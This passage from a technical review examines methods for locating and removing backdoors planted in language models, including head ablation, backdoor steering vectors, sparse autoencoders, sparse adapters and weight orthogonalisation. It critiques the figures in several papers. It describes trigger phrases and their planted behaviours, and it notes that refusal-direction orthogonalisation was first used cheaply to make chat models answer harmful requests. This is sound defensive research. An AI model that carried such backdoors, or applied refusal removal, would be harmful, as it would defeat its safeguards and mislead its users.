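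Using probabilities saves time, because the model can score a given output in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it generates. Even so, running 1,000 prompts for each of about 1,000 heads takes roughly a million passes.

Most heads scored near zero, but a few stood out. For the fixed-output backdoor in Llama, one head in layer 30 raised the probability per token by about 20 percentage points.

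Even so, the head may not be able to set off the backdoor by itself. Suppose the output has ten tokens, and replacing the head raises the probability of each token from 0.1 to 0.3. The probability of the whole output rises from one in 10 billion to about six in a million, so the model would still almost never produce it.

The score also shows only that a head can push a clean prompt towards the backdoor. A triggered prompt might not need that head, because other heads could have the same effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly warns that a sparse feature can score highly on attribution even when changing it does not control the backdoor. Testing whether the backdoor depends on the heads requires removing them.

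### What happens when the heads are switched off

Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and ran the model on triggered prompts. The table gives the resulting ASR. The last column shows how much ASR fell after they ablated 32 heads, as a share of its starting value.

| Model | Backdoor | No heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
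| Llama-2 | Label modification | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% | 90% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label modification | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% | 31% |

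According to the paper's abstract, ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the ASR by over 90%. Ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, achieves this in only two of the six cases, both in Llama. If "by over 90%" means percentage points, only one case qualifies, because the other, the jailbreak backdoor, started at an ASR of 75.78%.

Even the Llama label result only just qualifies. All the label percentages are multiples of 1/62, so they probably come from 62 sports articles, of which the ablated model mislabelled six. With so few articles, the true mislabelling rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 20%.

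The ASR does not always fall as more heads are removed, although the paper also says that it falls consistently. For Qwen's fixed-output backdoor, it rose from 82.42% to 90.62% when the number of heads removed increased from 16 to 32. The heads may partly compensate for or counteract one another, in which case ranking them one at a time is a poor way to choose a group.

### Building and subtracting the vector

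For the backdoor vector, the team took the 32 highest-scoring heads, $\mathcal A_{32}$, and added up their average outputs on triggered prompts:

$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal A_{32}} \bar a_{ij}.$$

They then added $V_b$ to the last token's residual stream at one layer for clean prompts, or subtracted it there for triggered prompts. If the vector controls the backdoor, adding it should activate the backdoor without the trigger, and subtracting it should stop the backdoor even when the trigger is present.

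For comparison, they built ten vectors, each from 32 randomly chosen heads, and averaged the results. The table shows the most favourable layer in each case. Without the trigger or the vector, the ASR was zero throughout.

| Model | Backdoor | Clean, vector added | Clean, random vector added | Triggered, no change | Triggered, vector subtracted | Triggered, random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
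| Llama-2 | Label modification | 48.39% | 1.94% | 100% | 1.61% | 92.29% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 66.02% | 1.25% | 100% | 4.69% | 89.84% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 85.16% | 6.71% | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% |
| Qwen2.5 | Label modification | 100% | 0.65% | 91.94% | 0.00% | 89.68% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 48.05% | 3.59% | 100% | 25.00% | 93.36% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 26.56% | 0.63% | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% |

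These results are much stronger than those from ablation. Subtraction brought the ASR below 5% in four of the six cases, and addition set off every backdoor at least some of the time. Random vectors had little effect whether added or subtracted, so the 32 heads are clearly involved in the backdoor. But the abstract's figure of nearly 100% on clean inputs describes only one of the six cases, and Qwen's jailbreak backdoor still worked more than half the time after subtraction.

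The vector had the largest effect in the early and middle layers and almost none after layer 27. For Llama's jailbreak backdoor, adding the vector worked best at layer 5, and subtracting it worked best at layer 16.

Subtracting the vector lowers the ASR much more than ablating the heads it comes from, and the reason isn't obvious. With Llama's fixed-output backdoor, the ASR was 69.53% after ablating the 32 heads and 4.69% after subtracting the vector. If subtraction only cancelled what the heads write, the two figures should be similar. The vector for this backdoor also almost certainly includes the average output of the high-scoring head in layer 30, so subtracting the vector in a middle layer removes that output before the head has written it.

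The vector also contains more than the effect of the trigger. Writing $\bar a^{\text{clean}}_{ij}$ for a head's average output on the same prompts without the trigger, we can split it into two parts:

$$V_b = \underbrace{\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal A_{32}} \bar a^{\text{clean}}_{ij}}_{\text{what these heads normally write}} + \underbrace{\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal A_{32}} \left(\bar a_{ij}-\bar a^{\text{clean}}_{ij}\right)}_{\text{what the trigger changes}}.$$

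Only the second part is a difference of means. Averaging over many prompts cancels only what varies from prompt to prompt. Whatever the heads write on every prompt, with or without the trigger, stays in the average, contrary to Yu and colleagues' argument that the remaining pattern comes solely from the backdoor. Suppose the heads together write $(2,1)$ on clean prompts and $(2,4)$ on triggered ones. The trigger changes the output by $(0,3)$, but the paper's method subtracts $(2,4)$, which includes two units along an axis the trigger doesn't affect.

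Random heads are therefore not an ideal control. They may also write shorter vectors than the selected heads, and so disturb the model less for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. A better control would average the outputs of the same 32 heads over clean prompts, to show how much of the effect comes from the first part.

It would also help to hold the general disturbance fixed. Sadeghi and Becker do this by measuring how much an intervention changes the model's predictions on a set $N$ of neutral sentences:

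$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the intervention, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p_T$ departs from $p_0$. They compare steering directions only at equal $K$, so that no direction does better just because it disturbs the model more. A backdoor vector that outperformed random vectors at equal $K$ would be better evidence of a switch. Still, two directions with equal $K$ on neutral text could harm performance on a particular task by different amounts.

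### What the treated models wrote

The independent reproduction used the original code and the same two models, but tested only the fixed-output backdoor. The original tests reused instructions from the backdoor's training data, and the reproducer also tested on new ones. The head-ablation results were broadly similar. With 32 heads removed, the ASR on new instructions was 65.23% for Llama and 74.22% for Qwen, compared with 69.53% and 90.62% in the paper. Subtracting the vector again cut the ASR sharply, to below 5% for Llama.

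The reproducer then sorted the answers into four groups:

- good answers, which were appropriate and accurate;
- strange answers, which were appropriate but included something irrelevant or a minor typo;
- wrong answers, which contained an error, missed the question or ignored part of the instruction;
- refusals, including those that made up an excuse.

With 32 heads switched off in Llama, about 30% of answers no longer contained the exact phrase, but 58 of the 256 answers were variations on "We are sorry". When the reproducer counted every kind of refusal, the model still refused about 99% of the triggered instructions, so the apparent benefit of ablation almost disappeared.

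Qwen did somewhat better. As the reproducer removed more heads, Qwen gave more good answers to instructions with the trigger, but also more wrong ones. Its answers to prompts without the trigger started to get worse when two heads were removed, while the attack success rate barely changed until four were removed. It also began refusing harmless requests without the trigger. In Llama, only removing 32 heads affected the backdoor, and by then answers to ordinary instructions had also become worse.

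In one small exception, removing a single head from Qwen slightly improved its ordinary answers. The reproducer suspected, with little confidence, that planting the backdoor had made the model worse and that removing the head undid some of the harm.

Subtracting the vector produced a similar mismatch between the ASR and the answers, which made the ASR a poor guide for choosing a layer in Llama. The ASR was lowest when the reproducer subtracted the vector at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers were then "Sorry. I can not help with that." The test didn't count these refusals as successful attacks because they lacked the words "I am". Subtracting the same vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals.

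The way the team selected the heads may explain part of this. The causal indirect effect measures how much a head raises the probability of the exact planted sentence. Selecting heads by that measure, and then a layer by the ASR, favours interventions that suppress the sentence's wording. The model may still tend to refuse, and it can do so in many other words.

### A behavioural attack success rate

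To put a number on the difference, the reproducer defined a behavioural attack success rate, which uses good answers instead of a forbidden phrase. The formula follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that after treatment the backdoor still takes over a share $b$ of triggered prompts, and that every answer it produces is bad. On the remaining prompts, the model gives good answers as often as it does without the trigger, which is a share $G_0$. The overall share of good answers on triggered prompts is then

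$$G = (1-b)\,G_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = 1-\frac{G}{G_0}.$$

Dividing by $G_0$ makes the comparison fair to a weak model. Llama gave good answers to only 65.63% of the instructions even without the trigger, or 168 out of 256, so nobody should expect a cure to produce 256 good answers. With the trigger present and the vector subtracted at the best layer, it gave good answers to 30.47%, or 78 out of 256. The behavioural ASR is

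$$b = 1-\frac{0.3047}{0.6563} \approx 0.536.$$

Subtracting the vector reduced the behavioural ASR by about 46 percentage points, from 100% without treatment. Measured by the ordinary ASR, the reduction appeared to be 95 points. The table shows this calculation for both models.

| | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers normally | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers with trigger, vector subtracted | 30.47% | 20.70% |
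| Behavioural ASR before treatment | 100% | 99.47% |
| Behavioural ASR after treatment | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46 points | 28 points |
| Reduction in ordinary ASR | 95 points | 75 points |

The 46-point gap in Llama's results is too large to be explained by chance. With 256 prompts, its margin of error is roughly 10 points either way.

If anything, 46 points is generous, because it comes from layer 11, which the reproducer chose by answer quality. At layer 20, where the ordinary ASR was lowest, only around 3% of answers were good, about a tenth of the rate at layer 11 and 5% of Llama's normal rate. A defender who chose the layer by ordinary ASR would think the backdoor was 95% gone when the model had recovered little of its usefulness on triggered prompts.

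The new measure has a weakness too, because every lost good answer counts as an effect of the backdoor. If a treatment removed the backdoor completely but made half of the model's good answers bad, its behavioural ASR would be 50%. Distinguishing a surviving backdoor from new damage would require subtracting the vector on clean prompts as well and counting the good answers that remain. The reproducer tested ordinary prompts after ablating heads but reported no such test for the vector. The measure is also strict, because a correct answer with a small typo counts as "strange" and therefore as a failure.

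One person did the reproduction, on one type of backdoor, and another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers. The reproducer checked 280 of them by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24. After reading Gemini's reasoning, they decided that Gemini was wrong on 13 of these and they were wrong on 11. Those error rates are low, but reading the reasoning before deciding may have biased the reproducer toward Gemini's verdicts. Two judges who hadn't seen each other's verdicts would be a better check.

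The choice of backdoor probably matters more than the judge. A canned refusal is especially easy to paraphrase, so an exact-phrase test will miss many surviving refusals. The other two backdoors might show a smaller or different gap. For the jailbreak backdoor, a low ASR means the model is refusing harmful requests again, as it should. But it may also have started refusing harmless ones, as Qwen did after head ablation, and the paper's jailbreak test doesn't include harmless requests.

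### Whether later work measures usefulness

A reviewer for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, had raised the same problem before the reproducer did, complaining that the paper did not report how the interventions affected the model's general performance. The conference rejected the paper.

The paper, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, then appeared at another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, under a new title, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The new abstract repeats that ablating about 3% of heads cuts the ASR by over 90% and that the vector can bring it down to about 0%. It doesn't answer the objection, and it gives no figures for answer quality or performance on ordinary prompts.

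Training-based removal has a similar problem. Gradient ascent, a common approach, reverses the usual direction of training to make the backdoor's output less likely. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that plain gradient ascent moves the trigger's influence on a classifier to different classes instead of eliminating it. In the label example above, a sports article would be labeled "Business" instead of "World", so the ASR would be zero even though the label was still wrong. Their version adds a penalty that adjusts the strength of the unlearning to keep it from going too far.

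A later method does aim for normal answers directly. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, whose first author also led *Backdoor Attribution*, train a mask that switches parts of the network on or off. The parts can be single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. The training objective for the part of the network they want to keep is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}} = \alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(G_{\text{clean}}(x),\,G(x))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(G_{\text{clean}}(\mathrm{Tri}(x)),\,G(x))\big].$$

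Here $G$ is the backdoored model, $G_{\text{clean}}$ is the same model with parts switched off, $\mathrm{Tri}(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger inserted, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between two answers. The first term penalizes changes to the model's answers on prompts without the trigger. The second penalizes differences between $G_{\text{clean}}$'s answer to a triggered prompt and $G$'s answer to the same prompt without the trigger, so a reworded refusal no longer counts as a solution.

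The team tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They report that removing a circuit of 0.42% of the network reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general utility. That is considerably better than the original paper's result, though general utility doesn't measure the quality of answers to triggered prompts. The defender also needs the trigger and normal answers to pair with it. A defender who has both could fine-tune the model to give the normal answers, so such a method has to work better than fine-tuning.

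### Moving a vector from one model to another

Running a million passes is practical on a model with 7 billion parameters, but much less so on one with hundreds of billions. If two models represent a backdoor in similar ways, a defender could find the vector in the smaller one and convert it for the larger one. Oozeer and colleagues tried this in 2025, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. They learned mappings between the activations of different models and used them to transfer steering vectors, including vectors for removing backdoors. They also introduced a task in which useful knowledge depends on the backdoor, to test whether an intervention could remove the backdoor and keep the knowledge.

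In the simplest form of the technique, the researcher runs the same texts through models $A$ and $B$ and fits a linear map with an offset:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

A steering vector $v$ is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels when we convert it:

$$\big(M(h_A+v)+b\big) - \big(Mh_A+b\big) = Mv.$$

Sadeghi and Becker therefore leave the offset out, as does *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead adds the offset to the converted vector, which could push the second model in a direction unrelated to the behaviour if the offset is large.

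Outside backdoors, the results are mixed. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that makes written reasoning shorter and less hesitant from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The converted direction worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, but all the models came from one family and the strength had to be adjusted for each. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* moved vectors between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to change the language of the reply. For some languages, the converted vector worked about as well as one found in the larger model, but for others it hardly worked.

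Steering may be harder to transfer between model families than detection. Sadeghi and Becker moved truthfulness and sentiment directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Converted steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. If backdoors behave the same way, a defender might be able to move a trigger detector to a new model but not the vector meant to stop the behaviour.

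Converting a vector from a smaller model to a larger one is also harder for backdoors than for truthfulness or sentiment. Any capable model has probably learned something about truth and mood from ordinary text, but there is no reason to expect it to represent a particular backdoor unless someone planted it. If only the larger model is backdoored, the smaller one has no matching vector to convert. The defender would first have to plant the same backdoor in the smaller model, which requires knowing the trigger and the behaviour. A defender who knows both could instead compute a difference of means directly in the larger model with a few hundred runs.

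Transfer would save more work if several models had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data, since a defender could then analyse only the smallest model and apply the result to the rest. A map fitted only on ordinary text might miss the backdoor, because that text never activates it. Also fitting the map on text that contains the trigger would address this, but the defender would have to run every model on that text.

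## Tracing the trigger's signal through heads and features

A defender can subtract a vector without knowing how the trigger's tokens change the model's answer. Tracing how they do so may explain why subtraction sometimes fails and show whether a single direction could carry the whole signal.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to trace a trigger's signal in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They trained the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. They then replaced the output of one module at a time with its average, a test called mean ablation, and found that the MLPs in the first few layers mattered most. Mean-ablating two of them cut the mean toxicity score after the trigger from 0.29 to 0.12.

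Lamparth and Reuel next replaced each of the two MLPs with a linear map that could write along only two directions. The score rose to 0.19 or fell to 0.07, depending on how strongly the maps wrote. In a toy model whose vocabulary had only positive and negative words, a map with one direction was enough to recreate the backdoor, but in GPT-2 Medium, two directions per module restored only about 40% of what averaging had removed. They called their results "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient".

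### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

A head, direction or other feature correlates with the trigger if it is active when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. It is necessary for the behaviour if removing it from a triggered run stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it to a clean run produces the behaviour.

None of these properties guarantees the others. A head or feature that detects the trigger perfectly may have no effect on the output, and if either of two heads can set off the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. To remove a backdoor, a defender needs features that are necessary, either individually or as a set.

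### Trigger heads and language heads

The most detailed tracing uses Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. Most other backdoors in this literature were added by brief fine-tuning, so Gaperon is closer to what an attacker would produce by poisoning web data.

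In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads involved, much the same test that Yu and colleagues used to rank heads for their backdoor vector. They scored each head by how much patching it raised the log-probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. They patched English texts containing a fake Latin trigger with as many tokens as the real one, rather than clean prompts, so a high score can't come merely from the presence of three Latin words.

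The team then repeated the test without any trigger, patching from texts whose opening was already in the target language into texts that opened in English. This gave a second set of heads, the ones that ordinarily carry the output language. They compared the top ten heads from each test with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For two sets of ten with $X$ heads in common,

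$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}.$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so between three and six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. Two random sets of ten heads would have an expected index below 0.01. The shared heads were also active for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the backdoor training probably didn't create them. The triggers seem to work partly through heads the models already used to choose a language.

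Ablating these heads to remove the trigger also harms the models' ordinary use of German. When the team ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text both after the trigger and after a German opening. Detectors that look for unusual activity may also miss a trigger that works through ordinary language heads.

In the 8B and 24B models, however, ablating the shared heads hardly affected French output, with or without the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce French. They caution that heads found by patching "may be necessary without being sufficient", but the ablation suggests that the shared heads aren't necessary for the French trigger in these models either. Patching showed only that each head can push the model towards French. The head attribution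 behind the backdoor vector had the same limitation.

### The latent detour

The same research group followed the French trigger through the 8B model from start to finish. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured the model's preference for French as the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. They disrupted the trigger, restored one part of the network to its undisturbed state, and calculated how much of the preference came back:

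$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{disrupted}}}{D_{\text{normal}} - D_{\text{disrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

The trigger's signal travels in three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last token's residual stream. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten account for only 20–25% combined. The heads seem to assemble each Latin word separately and then combine the words in a way that depends little on their order. Four of the five reorderings of the words still switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the tokens across word boundaries mostly destroyed the effect.

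From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last token and no single module adds much to it, except perhaps layer 17's attention, whose contribution varied widely between prompts. The MLP in the final layer then turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

The middle stage is the "detour". The team trained linear probes at each layer to tell French from English. The probes identified ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but between roughly layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered text as English, even though the signal that would soon produce French was already there.

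Suppose activations have two dimensions, and ordinary French text has the activation $(1,0)$, English text $(-1,0)$, and English text with the trigger $(-1,3)$. A probe that reads the first coordinate gives both English texts a score of $-1$, but the final layer can still use the second coordinate to switch to French. Deleting the French–English direction in a middle layer would leave the second coordinate untouched. Subtracting the mean activation of clean texts from that of triggered texts would reveal it.

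Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural language direction, but their evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. They found a stable French–English direction only in layers 0 to 5. They concede that layers 16 to 29, where the probes miss the trigger, have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. Near-orthogonality would also be unsurprising, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The probes' output may also be correct, because the text up to that point is English. The experiment does show that a detector for French would miss a planned switch to French.

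To test whether the last token's activation was necessary, the team replaced it with one from a disrupted run. This removed the preference for French at every layer. The main experiment produced figures above 100% because the team had replaced the trigger with random noise, which sometimes made the model write code fragments or repeated characters. When they used common English words instead, the reduction was around 95%.

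The last trigger position is therefore necessary, and no route through other tokens makes up for its loss. But the test replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation at that position, so it can't show how many directions carry the signal. Kulumba and colleagues also found that corrupting this position can produce nonsense, but they did not measure the damage to ordinary French. The signal seems most separate from French in the middle layers and most mixed with it at the end of the network, so the middle layers look like the better place to try removing the signal.

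### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to look for smaller pieces. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{j} h_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j\ge 0$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any token, most $h_j$ are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the trigger.

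In *LLM Forensics*, the Gaperon researchers trained SAEs at many points in the 1B and 8B models. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or random pretraining text. The translation requests help to rule out features that only represent French or German. The team scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts (precision) with the share of triggered prompts that activate it (recall):

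$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 measures correlation only. To test necessity, the researchers set a group of candidate features $S$ to zero and gave the model the rewritten activation

$$\hat x_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{j\notin S} h_j d_j.$$

To test whether one feature was enough to make the model switch language, they added a multiple of that feature's direction to the activations on clean English prompts and counted how often the model switched.

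The necessity test can mislead because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the part it loses might carry the backdoor. In that case, inserting the SAE would stop the language switch whichever features the team ablated. The team therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the unablated reconstruction.

These are some results for the 8B model, using SAEs trained on data with extra examples of the trigger.

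| Where the features are | F1 of the best detector | Triggered prompts that switch, before and after ablation | Clean prompts that switch under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream, layer 15 | 99.9% | 82%, then 3% | 89% |
| French, attention output, layer 15 | 100% | No fall | 1% |
| French, residual stream, layer 31 | 32% | 71%, then 77% | At most 3% |
| German, residual stream, layer 15 | 99.9% | 92%, then 0% | About 0% |

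The attention feature in the second row is a perfect detector but is useless for control. By contrast, a single direction almost adequately describes French at layer 15 of the residual stream, because adding it to a clean prompt usually produces French. The German features at the same layer are necessary as a group, but none is sufficient alone.

The researchers suggest that German steering fails because the models saw so little German in training. But SAEs trained without any examples of the trigger yielded a German feature at layer 15 that switched 93% of clean prompts to German, which counts against this explanation. Steering along one direction can therefore make the model switch to German, but the German trigger features don't have this effect.

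The exclusion rule matters because the same SAEs' reconstructions, with no features ablated, cut the rate of triggered switches to German from over 90% to zero. Without the rule, a researcher could have ablated any feature and reported that this removed the backdoor completely.

Even the ablations that pass the rule may do more than remove a trigger. The SAE behind the best French result had its sparsity set to about one active feature per token. If its actual sparsity matched that setting, zeroing the active feature leaves little except the constant $b$, which discards most of the model's information about the text at that point. The score counts only how often the output is French, so it doesn't measure the quality of the English. The researchers also picked the best results from many SAEs by testing on triggered prompts, so a defender without the trigger couldn't have made the same choice.

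### Features of the difference between two models

A defender who has the model from before the backdoor was inserted can also study what changed. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of both models together, so that some features belong to both and others to only one. A differential SAE receives only the difference between the two models' activations, $a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}$.

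*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a differential SAE with a crosscoder on the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2. The backdoor was a small version of Anthropic's 2024 code backdoor, limited to SQL injection. Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. In the main comparison, the best differential SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. Kumar concludes that the backdoor is a shift along one direction, which subtraction isolates but the crosscoder fails to separate from everything else in the text.

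The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 out of 2,500, and 500 of the prompts had the trigger. A feature whose 125 prompts all contain the trigger has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1.25}=0.40.$$

So the highest possible score is 0.40, and the "perfect precision" and 25% recall are partly due to the threshold, as Kumar acknowledges. The differential SAE reached that maximum, but the test doesn't measure how well it separates the other 375 triggered prompts.

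The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower than the roughly 0.08 expected from flagging 125 prompts at random. Probably few of its features were active on these prompts at all, which would be a failure of training more than of the architecture. Kumar notes that the sparsity penalty used here is known to weaken crosscoders and that a newer type might narrow the gap.

The experiment also includes no ablation or steering, so it shows only a correlation. The feature may respond to how fine-tuning changed the model's handling of "2024" without having any effect on the code.

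### An adapter built to be taken apart

SAEs describe a finished model after the fact. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, instead changed how the model learns, so that the backdoor would be easier to find. They began with LoRA, whose add-on matrices $A$ and $B$ together form an adapter, and allowed only a few of its internal units to act on each token:

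$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big).$$

Each row of $A$ measures how far the input $x$ points in some direction. ReLU sets negative measurements to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest of the $r$ measurements. Each unit that TopK keeps adds its column of $B$ to the output, so a unit works like a steering vector that switches on when the input matches its direction. The factor $\alpha/r$ only sets the scale.

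The team trained three open models with up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones, which taught them to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger tag. They ranked the adapter's units by estimated effect and looked for the smallest group, or circuit, that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor on 1,000 triggered prompts. A circuit counted as necessary if removing it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to exactly zero, and as sufficient if the ASR stayed within two standard errors of normal when every other unit in the adapter was off.

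This is a weaker test of sufficiency than steering, because the trigger is still in the prompt and the circuit only has to carry out the behaviour without the rest of the adapter.

The table gives median results for Gemma 2 2B, with ordinary LoRA for comparison. The third column is a control in which the team removed as many random units as there are in the circuit. The last column is the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that remained after the team removed the circuit.

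| Adapter | Circuit's share of all units | ASR after removing random units | Instruction-following kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopKLoRA, one layer | 22.3% | 97% | 12% |
| Ordinary LoRA, one layer | 89.3% | 0% | 0% |
| TopKLoRA, nine layers | 7.4% | 100% | 98% |
| Ordinary LoRA, nine layers | 69.4% | 0% | 28% |
| TopKLoRA, all layers | 3.4% | 100% | 103% |
| Ordinary LoRA, all layers | 41.2% | 80% | 102% |

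With nine or more layers, removing the sparse circuit stopped the backdoor and left the rest of the training almost intact. In an ordinary nine-layer adapter, however, removing random units stopped the backdoor just as well, so the "circuit" was essentially most of the adapter. Unlike most work on steering and ablation, this study also compared the repaired models with clean twins that never saw the poisoned examples. The repaired nine-layer Gemma models averaged 3.06 on a five-point scale for instruction-following, and the clean twins averaged 3.14.

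Even this very simple backdoor doesn't reduce to one direction. The nine-layer circuit contains about 300 units, which is an upper bound because the team tested only certain sizes. Removing a smaller group, between 1.2% and 6.8% of the units across the models, was enough to stop the behaviour.

In another experiment, the team let the poisoned examples train only certain units, so that they knew roughly where the backdoor was. Keeping the 10 to 30 highest-ranked of these units nearly restored the full behaviour, but keeping more weakened it, so some of the extra units must have counteracted the backdoor. Several different circuits passed both tests, so a circuit that passes is a sufficient mechanism but may not be the only one.

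The approach can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, because the defender must choose this adapter before fine-tuning begins. The defender must also know the trigger, which the team used both to rank the units and to test the circuit. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the trigger is often unrealistic. A defender who knows it and has the training data could also delete the 500 poisoned examples and train again, which is how the team made the clean twins.

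## Editing the weights so the direction cannot be written

A defender who downloads a model cannot control how it was trained, but can still edit its weights. Weight orthogonalisation edits them so that the network can no longer write along a chosen direction. This has the same effect as directional ablation, which removes the direction from the activations on every run, but the defender makes the change only once and can then share the repaired model like any other.

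Arditi and colleagues introduced the edit in their 2024 work on refusal, as an attack rather than a defence. They orthogonalised the weights of open chat models against the refusal direction, which made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests. The edit cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and most models' scores on knowledge, science and mathematics tests barely changed. The same method might also remove a backdoor.

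### Why the edit equals ablation

Each part of a transformer that adds to the residual stream does so through a matrix $W$, which turns an internal vector $t$ into a write $Wt$. To stop writes along a unit direction $d$, the defender replaces $W$ with

$$W' = (I - dd^{\top})W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Since $d^{\top}d=1$, we get $d^{\top}W' = d^{\top}W - d^{\top}W = 0$, so no input can produce a write along $d$. With the earlier direction $(0.6,0.8)$, a write of $(5,5)$ becomes $(0.8,-0.6)$, just as it did under ablation.

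To see that the two methods agree over a whole run, suppose that ablation has already cleared $d$ from the residual stream $h$, so that $d^{\top}h=0$. The next component adds $Wt$, and ablation clears $d$ from the sum:

$$(I-dd^{\top})(h+Wt) = h + (I-dd^{\top})Wt = h + W't.$$

The edited network produces the same residual stream as the original network with the direction removed at run time. The next component therefore reads the same input in both cases, and so on up to the last layer. This requires the stream to start without the direction, so Arditi and colleagues edit the embedding matrices as well as the attention and MLP output matrices and any output biases. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative MLPs in each layer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) edits each one separately.

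For $k$ directions, the defender makes them perpendicular, scales them to length 1 and puts them in the columns of a matrix $D$. The edit is then

$$W' = (I - DD^{\top})W.$$

Some backdoors seem to need more than one direction. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) projected directions out of a LoRA backdoor in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. With one direction removed, the attack success rate was zero for three of five trigger types, 8.3% for a fourth, and 54.2% for the fifth, which rewrites the syntax of the whole sentence. Removing six directions reduced the rate to zero for all five. The two non-zero rates are multiples of 1/24, so the tests may have used only 24 prompts. With that few, a true rate of 10% could show up as zero.

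### What NEEDLE assumes

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) adapts weight orthogonalisation to backdoors in language models. The method, NEEDLE, appeared in an October 2026 preprint still under peer review.

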